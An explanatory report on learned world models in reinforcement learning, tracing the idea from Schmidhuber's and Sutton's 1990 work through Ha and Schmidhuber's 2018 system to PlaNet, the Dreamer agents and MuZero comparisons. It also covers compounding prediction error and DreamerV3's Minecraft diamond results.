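# Learned world models in reinforcement learning: PlaNet, Dreamer and MuZero

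## How "world model" came to mean a learned dynamics model

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action. The agent learns the model from experience, then uses the predictions in place of some real trial and error, either to choose its next action or to practise. The most influential agents of this kind since 2018 have been PlaNet and its successor Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, and DeepMind's MuZero, best known for playing Go, chess and Atari games. The phrase "world model" is older than these agents and now has several meanings.

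### The agent, its reward and its model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In a simple example, the agent must balance a pole hinged to the top of a cart on a short track. At every time step it receives an observation, such as the cart's position and the pole's angle, or a camera image. It then picks an action, a push to the left or right, and gets a reward of one point if the pole is still up. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number a little below one. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the pole will never fall has a value of 100, and a state from which it will stay up for just two more steps has a value of 1.99.

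A model-free agent learns its policy or values directly from this experience. When the pole falls, the pushes that led up to the fall become less likely, but the agent doesn't store what a push does to the cart. A model-based agent learns what a push does, so it can work out the consequences without touching the cart. This matters most where real steps are costly, slow or unsafe, as Oh notes they can be in robotics and driving (*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, 2026).

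A model-based agent learns a dynamics model, a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. Since the same action in the same state may not always have the same result, the function often returns probabilities. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) writes the two parts as P(s′ | s, a), the probability distribution over the next state, and r(s, a), the reward.

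The agent has to infer the "state" from several observations, because one photograph of the cart does not show which way the pole is swinging. Predicting whole photographs would also be wasteful, since a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is 12,288 numbers, nearly all of them about the background. Most agents of this kind therefore compress what they have seen into a latent state, a vector of perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, and predict the next vector instead of the next picture. PlaNet evaluates thousands of candidate action sequences at every time step, which is practical because it predicts reward directly from the latent state without generating images (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*). Dreamer can predict thousands of futures in parallel because latent states take up little memory (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues,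 2019, *Dream to Control*).

### Controllers and models in 1990

In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, built an agent out of two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next. He called them the control network and the model network. The control network produced actions. The model network predicted every input the controller would receive next, including special "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that carried the reward. Because the model was a neural network, Schmidhuber could trace predicted pain backwards through it and calculate how to change each weight in the controller to reduce that pain. The model had to predict the ordinary inputs as well as the reward because an action leads to later pain through everything that happens in between.

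Schmidhuber offered two training schedules. In the sequential one, the model first learns from random interactions, then its weights are frozen and the controller learns. In the parallel one, they learn together, which keeps the model focused on situations the controller encounters but carries three risks. The model may be wrong, which makes the corrections it supplies wrong too. It may forget old situations as the controller moves into new ones. The controller may also settle on one action and repeat it, so the model never learns what the alternatives would have done.

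The test was to balance a pole on a cart without information about how fast either was moving. Before learning, the pole stayed up for about 25 steps on average; within a few hundred trials, some runs passed 1,000. But Schmidhuber got these best results with a "perfect model", which used hand-written equations of motion instead of the learned network.

Richard Sutton (1990) presented Dyna in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. Dyna is a class of agents that learn by trial and error, alternating between the real world and a learned model of it. Each real step improves both the policy and the model. The model then generates simulated steps, and the agent learns from them by the same trial-and-error rule. When acting, the agent follows its policy without planning first. In his 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning,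 Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton concedes that these world models are "ofttimes incorrect". Dreamer has the same basic structure, and Hafner and colleagues cite the 1991 paper for it.

By 1990 several groups were using "world model" to mean something an agent learns and then consults about its actions. It is hard to settle who used the phrase first, and it probably doesn't matter much. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, recalls using it in 1990 for a recurrent network that predicts a controller's inputs, and traces the general idea of a mental model to Plato and Aristotle. His conference paper on the two networks uses only the term "model network". At the same conference, Sutton wrote of an agent that "learns a world model", and Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) put the phrase in their title, *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*. Thrun and colleagues chained copies of their model, one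 for each action in a plan, fed each predicted state into the next copy, and then adjusted the whole plan to raise the predicted reward.

### The 2018 system: V, M and C

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) rebuilt the controller-and-model pair with modern networks and video-game images. The paper brought the phrase "world model" into common use. They first recorded the frames and actions from 10,000 runs of a game in which an agent acted at random, then trained three components one after another.

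The vision network, V, is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a 64-by-64 frame into a latent vector z (32 numbers for the car-racing game), and its decoder reconstructs the frame from z. Training reduces the difference between the original and reconstructed frames, while a second loss term keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal distribution.

M, the memory network, is a recurrent network trained on the recorded runs after V has turned every frame into a vector. It estimates P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ), the probability distribution of the next vector given the action, the current vector and the hidden state h, which carries the memory of what came before. Ha and Schmidhuber had M output a mixture of five bell curves because a single best guess could average two distinct outcomes, such as a monster firing or not firing, and match neither.

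C, the controller, is one linear layer: aₜ = W[zₜ hₜ] + b. For car racing it has 32 + 256 inputs and three outputs (steering, accelerator and brake), giving it 867 parameters, against 4.3 million in V and 422,000 in M. Ha and Schmidhuber kept C small because it is hard to tell from a final score which of several million weights to credit, whereas an error in a predicted frame yields a correction for every weight. They therefore put nearly all the capacity into V and M, which could learn from prediction, and trained only C on the reward. They used an evolution strategy, which tries 64 variants of the controller, scores each over 16 runs, moves towards the better ones and repeats.

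Ha and Schmidhuber trained V and M separately, though joint training was possible in principle. They found this more practical because each model took less than an hour to train on a single graphics processor and needed little tuning.

The car-racing game shows a car from above on a randomly generated track, and counts as solved when an agent averages 900 over 100 consecutive trials. With z alone, C scored 632 ± 251 and wobbled on sharp corners. Adding a layer to C raised the score to 788 ± 141. With both z and h, the agent scored 906 ± 21, narrowly passing the threshold and becoming the first reported agent to solve the task. The best earlier entry on the public leaderboard had scored 838. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version, also reports a longer test of 1,024 trials, in which the best agent averaged 900.46.

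This result is evidence that learning to predict yields useful features. The gain came from h, which contains hints about what is coming because M learned it by training to predict. The result doesn't show whether an agent can learn inside a model's predictions, because C trained on the real game and never used M to simulate where a turn would lead. Ha and Schmidhuber turned to a different game to test that.

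### Training inside the model, and cheating it

In the Take Cover scenario of VizDoom, a research version of the shooter *Doom*, monsters across a room throw fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solved. Ha and Schmidhuber trained M to also predict whether the agent dies in the next frame. M could then replace the game during training. Given an action, it returned the next latent vector and whether the agent was still alive, without using the game engine or any images. C trained entirely inside M, where it averaged 918 steps. In the real game, without further training, it averaged 1,092. The best earlier score on the leaderboard was 820.

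In early attempts, C found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in M from ever shooting, or that made a fireball vanish as it began to form. Neither trick works in *Doom*. This is called model exploitation, where a policy scores well by using the model's errors and then fails in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. M had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches, and training C for a high score pushes it toward those situations. C could also read M's hidden state, which is a bit like letting a player see the game console's memory.

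Their remedy was noise. M outputs probabilities, and something has to draw an actual next vector from them. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how far those draws scatter. Near zero, M almost always returns its likeliest prediction; above one, unlikely outcomes turn up more often than M's own estimates warrant. A trick that depends on M responding in one exact way stops being dependable. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tried each in the real game:

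| Temperature τ | Steps survived inside M | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The two controllers with near-perfect scores inside M did worse in the real game than an agent that acts at random, which survives 210 steps. At τ = 0.10, M had become almost deterministic and never switched to the part of its mixture in which fireballs form, so any behaviour would earn a near-perfect score. At τ = 1.30, the imagined game was so erratic that C learned a cautious policy which only just passed. The scores inside M fall steadily as τ rises, so finding the best setting, 1.15, required testing the controllers in the real game.

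Another limit was the use of recordings of random play. These were enough for these two games, but in a harder one an agent that acts at random never sees most of what matters. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop for such cases (act, retrain the model on the new data, retrain the controller, act again), which PlaNet and Dreamer both adopted in some form. V also reproduced some irrelevant details and missed important ones, because it was trained only to reproduce images. The conference version reports that V accurately redrew the brick pattern on the walls in *Doom*, which doesn't affect survival, but failed to redraw the road tiles in the racing game, which earn the agent its reward. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training V together with a model that predicts reward, though V might then need retraining for each new task.

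### One kind of model under several names

Later papers used different terms. PlaNet used "latent dynamics model", even though David Ha was a co-author. Hafner and colleagues shared the worry about cheating, and gave the model a random component (as part of a design called the recurrent state-space model) partly because a planner can easily exploit a deterministic one. Dreamer used "world model" throughout, and applied the term retroactively to "the world model used by PlaNet". The title of DeepMind's MuZero paper ends "by Planning with a Learned Model", and that model predicts only reward, value and policy, without reconstructing the board or the screen. The Dreamer paper cites MuZero's approach as one possible way to train latent dynamics, so Hafner and colleagues evidently saw the two as variants of the same thing.

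Outside this literature, the phrase has spread more widely. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, traces many current projects to the 2018 paper, but the projects vary. Google's Project Genie generates photorealistic scenes that a user can move through. Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs works on three-dimensional space, and Nvidia's Cosmos Lab works on simulated worlds for training. Robots are a common application, and CNA's *How AI ‘world models’ are helping robots learn to adapt* (2026) describes machines that anticipate how their surroundings could change. The loosest definition may be in *From language models to world models*, by the French data-protection authority CNIL, where the aim is to "understand the physical world" and only "in some cases" to predict anything.

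Interactive video generators are the most similar to the RL models, since they also take an action and return what comes next, but they return images and usually no reward. (Dreamer 4 is an RL agent whose model is also an interactive video model.) Claims that a language model "has a world model" use the term in a sense further from RL. They refer to information a network has learned about what its text describes, such as where the pieces are on a board after a list of moves. Oh calls these world models implicit rather than explicit because they have no separate dynamics function that can be given a state and an action.

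From here on, this report uses "world model" in the explicit RL sense, to mean a learned dynamics model that predicts future states and rewards from the current state and a proposed action. This includes MuZero's model, whatever the MuZero paper calls it.

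## From PlaNet to DreamerV2: planning and practising in a latent model

Unlike Ha and Schmidhuber's system, PlaNet trains every part of its model together and keeps collecting data as the model improves. It starts with five episodes of random actions. It then repeatedly trains for 100 updates, uses the model to play another episode and adds that episode to its dataset. At every time step, PlaNet uses the model to search for a good sequence of actions, rather than relying on a policy network. Dreamer keeps PlaNet's model but replaces the search with a policy trained on sequences the model generates.

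### The recurrent state-space model

Both agents use the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Its latent state has two parts, a memory vector h (200 numbers in PlaNet) and a random vector s (30 numbers). At each time step t it has five components, where "~" means "drawn from":

- Memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Prediction before seeing the image (the prior): sₜ ~ p(sₜ | hₜ)
- Estimate after seeing the image (the posterior): sₜ ~ q(sₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
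- Image: oₜ ~ p(oₜ | hₜ, sₜ)
- Reward: rₜ ~ p(rₜ | hₜ, sₜ)

The function f is a recurrent network with no randomness. The prior and the posterior are each a set of 30 bell curves whose means and widths are computed by a network. The posterior's network is the encoder, which also receives the current camera image oₜ. After a push on the cart, the prior might spread over several possible pole angles. Once the image arrives, the posterior narrows to the actual angle. When the agent looks ahead, it has no future images, so it relies on the prior alone.

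Training minimises one loss, summed over the steps of a recorded sequence:

L = Σₜ ( −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, sₜ) + KL[ q(sₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | hₜ) ] )

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The image network outputs a bell curve of fixed width for each pixel, so this term amounts to the squared difference between the real image and the reconstructed one. The second term measures the error in the predicted reward in the same way. The third, the KL divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It is zero when they match; for two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.5 if their means are 1 apart and 2 if they are 2 apart. Reducing it pulls the prior towards the posterior, which is how the model learns to predict. It also pulls the posterior towards the prior, which discourages the encoder from storing details the model could not have predicted. This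 term would be useless on its own, because the posterior could match the prior perfectly by ignoring the images. PlaNet stops penalising the divergence once it is below 3, so each image can add a little new information without being penalised.

The RSSM combines deterministic and random parts because a model with only one of them has weaknesses. A purely deterministic model is easy to exploit and predicts only one future for each action sequence. A purely random model redraws its whole state at every step, so it can lose information it needs later, for example when the cart rolls out of the camera's view. Hafner and colleagues trained PlaNet with each of these models and with the RSSM, and found that both parts helped on all six test tasks. The random part mattered more, because the agent did not learn without it. They suggest that the tasks look partly random to the agent, since the first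 image doesn't reveal the full starting state. The noise may also favour plans with a safety margin, much as a higher temperature did in *Doom*.

The KL term only trains predictions one step ahead, although PlaNet's planner chains 12 of them. A model that was perfect at one step would be perfect at 12, but a limited model might do better if trained directly on longer predictions. PlaNet's paper proposed latent overshooting, which also trains predictions made several steps ahead to match the posterior. The final agent doesn't use it, although it is one of the main ideas in the abstract. It substantially helped some other models but slightly lowered the RSSM's scores.

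### PlaNet's search

PlaNet chooses actions by the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly narrows a distribution over action sequences:

1. For each of the next 12 steps, start with a bell curve over actions, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw 1,000 action sequences, run each one through the model, and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the best 100 sequences, and refit the mean and spread of each curve to them.
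4. After 10 rounds of drawing and refitting, carry out the mean action for the first step only.

When the next image arrives, the planner starts again from the wide curves. One decision therefore takes about 1,000 × 10 × 12 = 120,000 predicted steps. PlaNet repeats each chosen action for two to eight simulator steps, depending on the task. If it repeats each action for four steps, an episode of 1,000 simulator steps takes 250 decisions and 30 million predicted steps.

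The tests used six simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, each with a maximum score of 1,000. Camera images were the only observations. D4PG was the leading model-free agent on these tasks. The last column shows the same planner using the true simulator instead of the learned model.

| Task | D4PG, 100,000 episodes | PlaNet, 1,000 episodes | Planner with true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
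| Cartpole swing-up | 862 | 821 | 850 |
| Reacher | 967 | 832 | 964 |
| Cheetah run | 524 | 662 | 656 |
| Finger spin | 985 | 700 | 825 |
| Cup catch | 980 | 930 | 993 |
| Walker walk | 968 | 951 | 994 |

PlaNet came close to D4PG on most tasks with a hundredth of the episodes. On cheetah it beat D4PG and matched the planner that used the true simulator, so model errors apparently lowered its score very little there. On finger spin, this planner would have scored 160 points below D4PG even with a perfect model, so the search also limited PlaNet's score.

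PlaNet did worse on every task when it took the best of 1,000 random action sequences without refining them. It also failed on cartpole, finger and walker when it trained only on episodes of random actions, which supports Ha and Schmidhuber's proposal to alternate between acting and retraining.

A longer planning horizon can lower the score. Hafner and colleagues varied the horizon on the cheetah task, planning with the true simulator. Six steps were too few, about eight worked best, and much longer horizons did worse because there were too many possible action sequences to search.

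### DreamerV1: an actor and a critic

PlaNet discards nearly all of each plan and doesn't count any reward after the twelfth step. The first Dreamer, now known as DreamerV1, addresses both problems by adding two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which takes a latent state and outputs an action. The critic estimates the value of a latent state, including rewards that arrive after an imagined sequence ends.

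Each training batch contains 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps. The encoder turns these into 2,500 latent states, and the actor and world model imagine the next 15 steps from each one. Dreamer then updates the actor and critic on the imagined sequences while keeping the world model fixed. To act in the real environment, Dreamer needs only the encoder and one pass through the actor.

Both networks learn from a target known as the λ-return (lambda-return). For every imagined step except the last,

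Vₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁],

where v is the critic's estimate and V is the λ-return. At the last step there is no later λ-return, so the formula is just the reward plus γ times the critic's estimate of the next state. Suppose a sequence has two steps with rewards of 0 and 1, the critic values the states that follow them at 2 and 4, γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5. Working backwards:

- Second step: 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6
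- First step: 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4.6) = 2.97

With λ = 0, the first step's target would be 1.8, which relies on the critic straight away. With λ = 1, it would be 4.14, which uses both predicted rewards before the critic's estimate. The λ-return blends the two, which reduces the effect of errors in either the critic or the later predictions. Dreamer sets λ to 0.95 and γ to 0.99, so it gives most weight to the longer predictions.

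The critic learns to match the λ-returns, and the actor learns to increase them. DreamerV1 trains the actor by passing gradients back through the model. The predicted rewards and values depend on the latent states, which depend on earlier actions and therefore on the actor's weights. Every link is a neural network, so the chain rule gives the effect of each weight on the final result. Random draws would normally break this chain, so Dreamer draws the noise ε separately and computes the action as tanh(μ + σε), which is differentiable with respect to the actor's outputs μ and σ. Schmidhuber similarly traced predicted pain back to his controller in 1990. PlaNet's search, by contrast, identifies which action sequences scored well but not which direction would improve them.

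Hafner and colleagues report average scores on 20 control tasks of 823 for DreamerV1 and 333 for PlaNet, both after 5 million environment steps, and 786 for D4PG after 100 million. Part of the gap to PlaNet arises because they re-ran it with two repeats of each action on every task, whereas the original paper had tuned this number. In the re-run, PlaNet's cartpole swing-up score fell from 821 to 313. D4PG has no scores for two four-legged tasks, so its average covers only the other 18. DreamerV1 averages 814 on those 18. D4PG is ahead on 12 of them, often narrowly, but DreamerV1 has the higher average because it leads by a wide margin on a few, such as acrobot swing-up (365 to 92) and cheetah (895 to 524). DreamerV1's clearer advantage over D4PG is that it needed a twentieth of the data.

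The critic was essential on tasks where reward comes late. An actor trained only on the rewards inside the imagined sequence could walk, but failed on tasks such as acrobot and hopper. Dropping the search also made Dreamer faster than PlaNet, with a million environment steps taking about 3 hours instead of 11.

### DreamerV2: categories instead of bell curves

DreamerV1 learned some Atari games but wasn't competitive across the whole set. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which changed the model in two main ways. First, it replaced the bell curves in s with 32 categorical variables, each with 32 possible values. Categorical variables can give distinct outcomes separate probabilities, as the mixture of bell curves in Ha and Schmidhuber's M could. Drawing a category has no useful derivative, so DreamerV2 substitutes the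 derivative of the probabilities, a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. The categorical version did better than the bell-curve version on 42 of 55 games and worse on 8. Hafner and colleagues offer several explanations but say they don't know which is right.

DreamerV2's other change is KL balancing. The KL term pulls the prior towards the posterior and the posterior towards the prior. Early in training the prior is poor, so pulling the posterior towards it would discard useful information from the image. DreamerV2 therefore gives a weight of 0.8 to moving the prior and 0.2 to moving the posterior. This helped on 44 games and hurt on 6.

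DreamerV2 also trained its Atari actor with the older Reinforce method instead of passing gradients through the model, as Dreamer had. Reinforce makes an action more likely if its λ-return exceeds the critic's estimate. For continuous control, gradients through the model still worked much better.

Hafner and colleagues trained a separate DreamerV2 agent on each of 55 Atari games for 200 million frames. Each run took under 10 days on one graphics processor, and each agent received 50 million real inputs and practised on 468 billion imagined states. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 1, DreamerV2's median score was 2.15, against 1.47 for Rainbow, a strong model-free agent. DreamerV2 was the first agent to reach human level on this benchmark by learning only inside a separately trained world model.

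Whether DreamerV2 reaches human level depends on the measure. A median can stay high even if an agent fails at nearly half the games. Hafner and colleagues prefer to normalise each score by the human world record, cap the result at 1 and take the mean across games. By that measure DreamerV2 scored 0.28 and Rainbow 0.17. DreamerV3 and other agents have since passed these scores, as well as those of PlaNet and DreamerV1.

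The tests also show how much these models depend on learning from images. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from shaping the latent state, DreamerV2 did worse on 51 games. When they stopped the reward loss from doing so, it did worse on only 22 and better on 15. A weakness of reconstruction is that tiny objects add almost nothing to the image loss, which may be why DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, where the ball is a single pixel.

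In *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020) compared five model designs, using a cross-entropy planner and no actor or critic. When trained on the same recorded data, a model that predicted only reward scored 217 on the cheetah task, while the best image-predicting models scored about 500. Predicting in latent space rather than predicting the next image directly made little difference to task scores. At least for planners of this kind, the case for latent prediction therefore rests more on speed and memory use than on better decisions.

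### Compounding error and the length of imagined sequences

When a model looks several steps ahead, each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so early errors carry forward. Suppose each prediction adds an error e, and the system multiplies any existing error by L. After k steps the total is e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). If L is 0.8, as it might be for a pendulum coming to rest, the total never exceeds 5e. If L is 1.2, as it might be for a falling pole, the total is 72e after 15 steps and about 45,000e after 50. Real systems are less regular, but Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, also found that the system's dynamics affect the size and shape of the error more than anything else they varied.

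Dreamer limits the problem by starting each imagined sequence from a state based on real observations and stopping after 15 steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives a theoretical reason for this by bounding how much worse a policy can do in the real environment than in the model. If imagined sequences run for the whole task, the bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). If they branch off from real states and last k steps, the model-error term grows in proportion to k. With γ = 0.99 and k = 15, the multiplier on the model error falls from 9,900 to 1,500.

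Taken literally, though, Janner and colleagues' guarantee is best at k = 0, which means not using the model. They could justify a longer sequence only after measuring how well models generalise to slightly different policies. Short sequences also rely more on the critic, which may have errors of its own.

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, retrained a DreamerV3 walker on 64-step imagined sequences. It scored about 400, compared with 955 with the usual 15 steps. They don't claim that model error caused the drop, because long-horizon training can be unstable for other reasons. They also argue that "compounding error" is too vague, since it doesn't identify which error compounds. When they made the floor slippery, the walker's real score collapsed, but their measure of the imagined motion hardly changed. The model may have lacked evidence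 of the change, since it saw only five observations, less than one stride, before predicting.

A planner with no critic can't stop planning at 15 steps if its goal is 75 steps away. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, tested this on a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position shown in an image. DINO-WM, which plans with a single model, succeeded 84% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, 16% at 50 steps and never at 75. Their own system, ID-WM, succeeded 90%, 60% and 50% of the time at the same distances.

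ID-WM splits the planning between two models. The high-level model takes the current state and a vector of random noise, and generates a state the agent could reach within 25 steps. The planner searches over noise vectors for a chain of five such states, or subgoals, that ends near the target. It then uses an ordinary world model to find the actions that lead to each subgoal in turn. The planner can still exploit the model, because extreme noise vectors can produce impossible jumps, so Zhou and colleagues penalise them. Across six tests with positions instead of images as input, ID-WM raised average success from 41% with a single model to 96%, but took about three times as long to reach a goal. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) instead predicts a whole span of future states at once, so it doesn't have to feed each prediction within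 the span into the next.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the single model's failures to compounding error rather than too little search, because replanning three times as often raised its success on random goals only from 21% to 28%, against 77% for ID-WM. But replanning more often doesn't make each search easier. The single-model planner still had to choose 25 steps at once from 300 samples per round, while ID-WM chose five at a time. PlaNet's cheetah test showed that this kind of search can fail over long horizons even with a perfect model. Running the single-model planner on the true simulator would distinguish between the two explanations.

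## DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamond task

An RL agent that does well in one domain usually needs retuning for another, because its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, may suit only a certain size of reward or kind of image. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which uses one set of hyperparameters for more than 150 tasks. An April 2024 revision changed the algorithm and the experiments, and the final version appeared in *Nature* as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025).

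DreamerV3 keeps DreamerV2's basic design, an RSSM with categorical variables, plus an actor and critic that learn from imagined sequences. It uses a single set of hyperparameters, with a few exceptions. In the revision, the robot-control agents use a model with 12 million parameters and the others use 200 million. The agent also trains on each recorded step between 32 and 1,024 times, depending on the benchmark.

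### Handling rewards and images of any scale

A network that predicts rewards of 1,000 with a squared error gets enormous corrections early in training, while one that predicts rewards of 0.1 gets tiny ones. DreamerV3 compresses such numbers with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog function turns 1,000 into about 6.9 and −1,000 into about −6.9, but barely changes 0.1. The network predicts the compressed number, and the inverse function, symexp, restores the original scale. DreamerV3 also uses symlog for observations that are lists of numbers, such as joint positions.

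Symlog alone can produce badly wrong predictions when the target is random. Suppose a state leads to a reward of 1,000 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 500. A network trained with squared error on the compressed targets, 6.9 and 0, learns to predict about 3.45, which symexp converts to a reward of about 31.

DreamerV3 therefore predicts rewards and values as probabilities over a fixed set of numbers, called bins, whose spacing grows exponentially away from zero. If the target is 7 and the nearest bins are 6 and 10, the network learns to put a probability of 0.75 on 6 and 0.25 on 10. These are called two-hot targets because only two entries are above zero. The prediction is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. With this method, the size of each correction no longer depends on the size of the reward. The 2023 critic took the average before applying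 symexp, so it would still give 31 in the example above. The revised version averages the bins on their original scale and gives 500.

Before DreamerV3, the KL term, which pulls the prior and posterior together, also needed tuning. The pull has to be strong for detailed 3D scenes, so that the latent state leaves out irrelevant detail, but weak for games in which single pixels matter. DreamerV3 combines DreamerV2's KL balancing with "free bits", a threshold like PlaNet's below which the KL term has no effect on training. The threshold is now 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), and the pull on the posterior is weighted a tenth as heavily as the pull on the prior.

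The scale of returns also affects the actor. It receives a small bonus for keeping its actions random, which makes it explore, but a fixed bonus is negligible beside returns in the thousands. DreamerV3 measures the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns and divides returns by that gap if it is above 1. Returns between 0 and 500, for example, shrink to roughly 0 to 1. DreamerV3 doesn't scale up small returns, such as those between 0 and 0.01, because doing so would mostly amplify noise and could stop an agent exploring before it has found any reward. Using percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum prevents a few lucky episodes from setting the scale.

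### Comparisons with PPO and MuZero

Hafner and colleagues' main baseline was PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, which they also ran with one set of hyperparameters. Most of the other agents in the table are specialized agents that their designers had tuned for the benchmark. All scores are from the April 2024 revision.

| Benchmark and measure | PPO | Best other agent listed | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
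| Atari, 200 million frames (median, human = 100) | 180 | MuZero, 693 | 830 |
| Atari, 400,000 frames (mean, human = 100) | 11 | IRIS, 105 | 125 |
| ProcGen, games with random levels (normalised mean) | 43 | PPG, 65 | 66 |
| DMLab, 3D mazes and puzzles (capped mean, human = 100) | 36 | R2D2+, 85, with 100 times the data | 71 |
| Robot control from images (mean, maximum 1,000) | 94 | DrQ-v2, 770 | 861 |
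| Robot control from joint data (mean, maximum 1,000) | 94 | DMPO, 801 | 871 |

DreamerV3 beats PPO by a wide margin everywhere, but some of its leads over the specialists are slim, and it trails them in some comparisons. On DMLab, it scored below R2D2+, which had 100 times as much data as DreamerV3, but above IMPALA, which reached 66 with 10 times as much. On the small Atari benchmark, its median is 49, just below TWM's 51. The table leaves out EfficientZero, a relative of MuZero with a mean of 190 on that benchmark, because EfficientZero used different game settings. Hafner and colleagues had earlier claimed that DreamerV3 set the state of the art on control from joint data. In the *Nature* paper, they added a newer model-based agent, TD-MPC2, and described DreamerV3 as matching the state of the art.

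In the January 2023 preprint, DreamerV3 scored a median of 302% on Atari and was compared mainly with DreamerV2 and two model-free agents. The revised agent's median of 830% beats MuZero's published score, and it also leads on the mean and on the capped world-record measure that Hafner and colleagues prefer (38% to 34%). But the two agents have very different strengths. MuZero scored about 201,000 on Beam Rider to DreamerV3's 37,000, while DreamerV3 scored about 803,000 on Chopper Command to MuZero's 9,000.

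Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 with parts removed on 14 varied tasks. Among the new techniques, the KL changes mattered most, followed by return scaling and two-hot targets, but each mattered only on some tasks. They also stopped either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state. Blocking the reconstruction loss hurt performance far more, as it had with DreamerV2. The agent therefore gets most of what it needs to know about its surroundings from learning to reconstruct its observations, which requires no reward.

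Reconstruction may not be the only way to get this benefit. Dreamer-CDP, which Zenke Lab announced in *New paper* (2026), predicts the next internal representation instead of the next image. It matched a reconstruction-based Dreamer on Crafter, a simplified 2D game inspired by Minecraft. This result, from a single benchmark, suggests that the agent needs a rich prediction target but that the target doesn't have to be pixels.

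### The diamond task

Getting a diamond in Minecraft requires a long chain of steps. The player collects logs, makes planks and sticks, builds a crafting table and makes a wooden pickaxe. With the wooden pickaxe, the player mines stone to make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player then smelts the ore into ingots in a furnace and makes an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

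Hafner and colleagues built their version of the task on MineRL, a research environment for the game:

- Observations: a 64-by-64 colour image, the number of each item in the inventory, the highest number of each so far in the episode, the item in hand, and levels of health, hunger and breath.
- Actions: 25 choices, such as walking, turning the camera, attacking and placing an item. Crafting a tool takes a single action, with no need to move items around a menu with the mouse.
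- Rewards: +1 the first time in each episode that the agent obtains each of 12 items (logs, planks, sticks, cobblestone, iron ore, iron ingots, a crafting table, a furnace, the three pickaxes and the diamond itself). The agent also gains or loses 0.01 for each heart of health.
- Episodes: a new random world each time, until the agent dies or reaches 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes at 20 steps a second.

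Blocks also break much faster than in the normal game, where a player has to hold the mouse button down and loses all progress by letting go. Hafner and colleagues calculate that an agent choosing randomly among 25 actions would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of holding the button for 400 steps, or 20 seconds. They also write, however, that a block takes "a few seconds" to break. For three seconds, the probability would still be about 10⁻⁸⁴.

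In the revision and the *Nature* paper, all 10 DreamerV3 runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Each run took about nine days on one GPU. PPO and two other model-free agents, IMPALA and Rainbow, never found a diamond. DreamerV3's average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. At the end of training, DreamerV3 still obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

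Both figures are correct because they measure different things. A run succeeds if it finds one diamond at any point in training, and 100 million steps allow at least 2,778 episodes, or more if the agent dies early. If the success rate averaged 0.2% per episode, a run would find five or six diamonds on average and have a 99.6% chance of finding at least one. So DreamerV3 can discover how to get a diamond but is far from doing so reliably. In the 2023 preprint, Hafner and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that human experts can typically find diamonds in any world.

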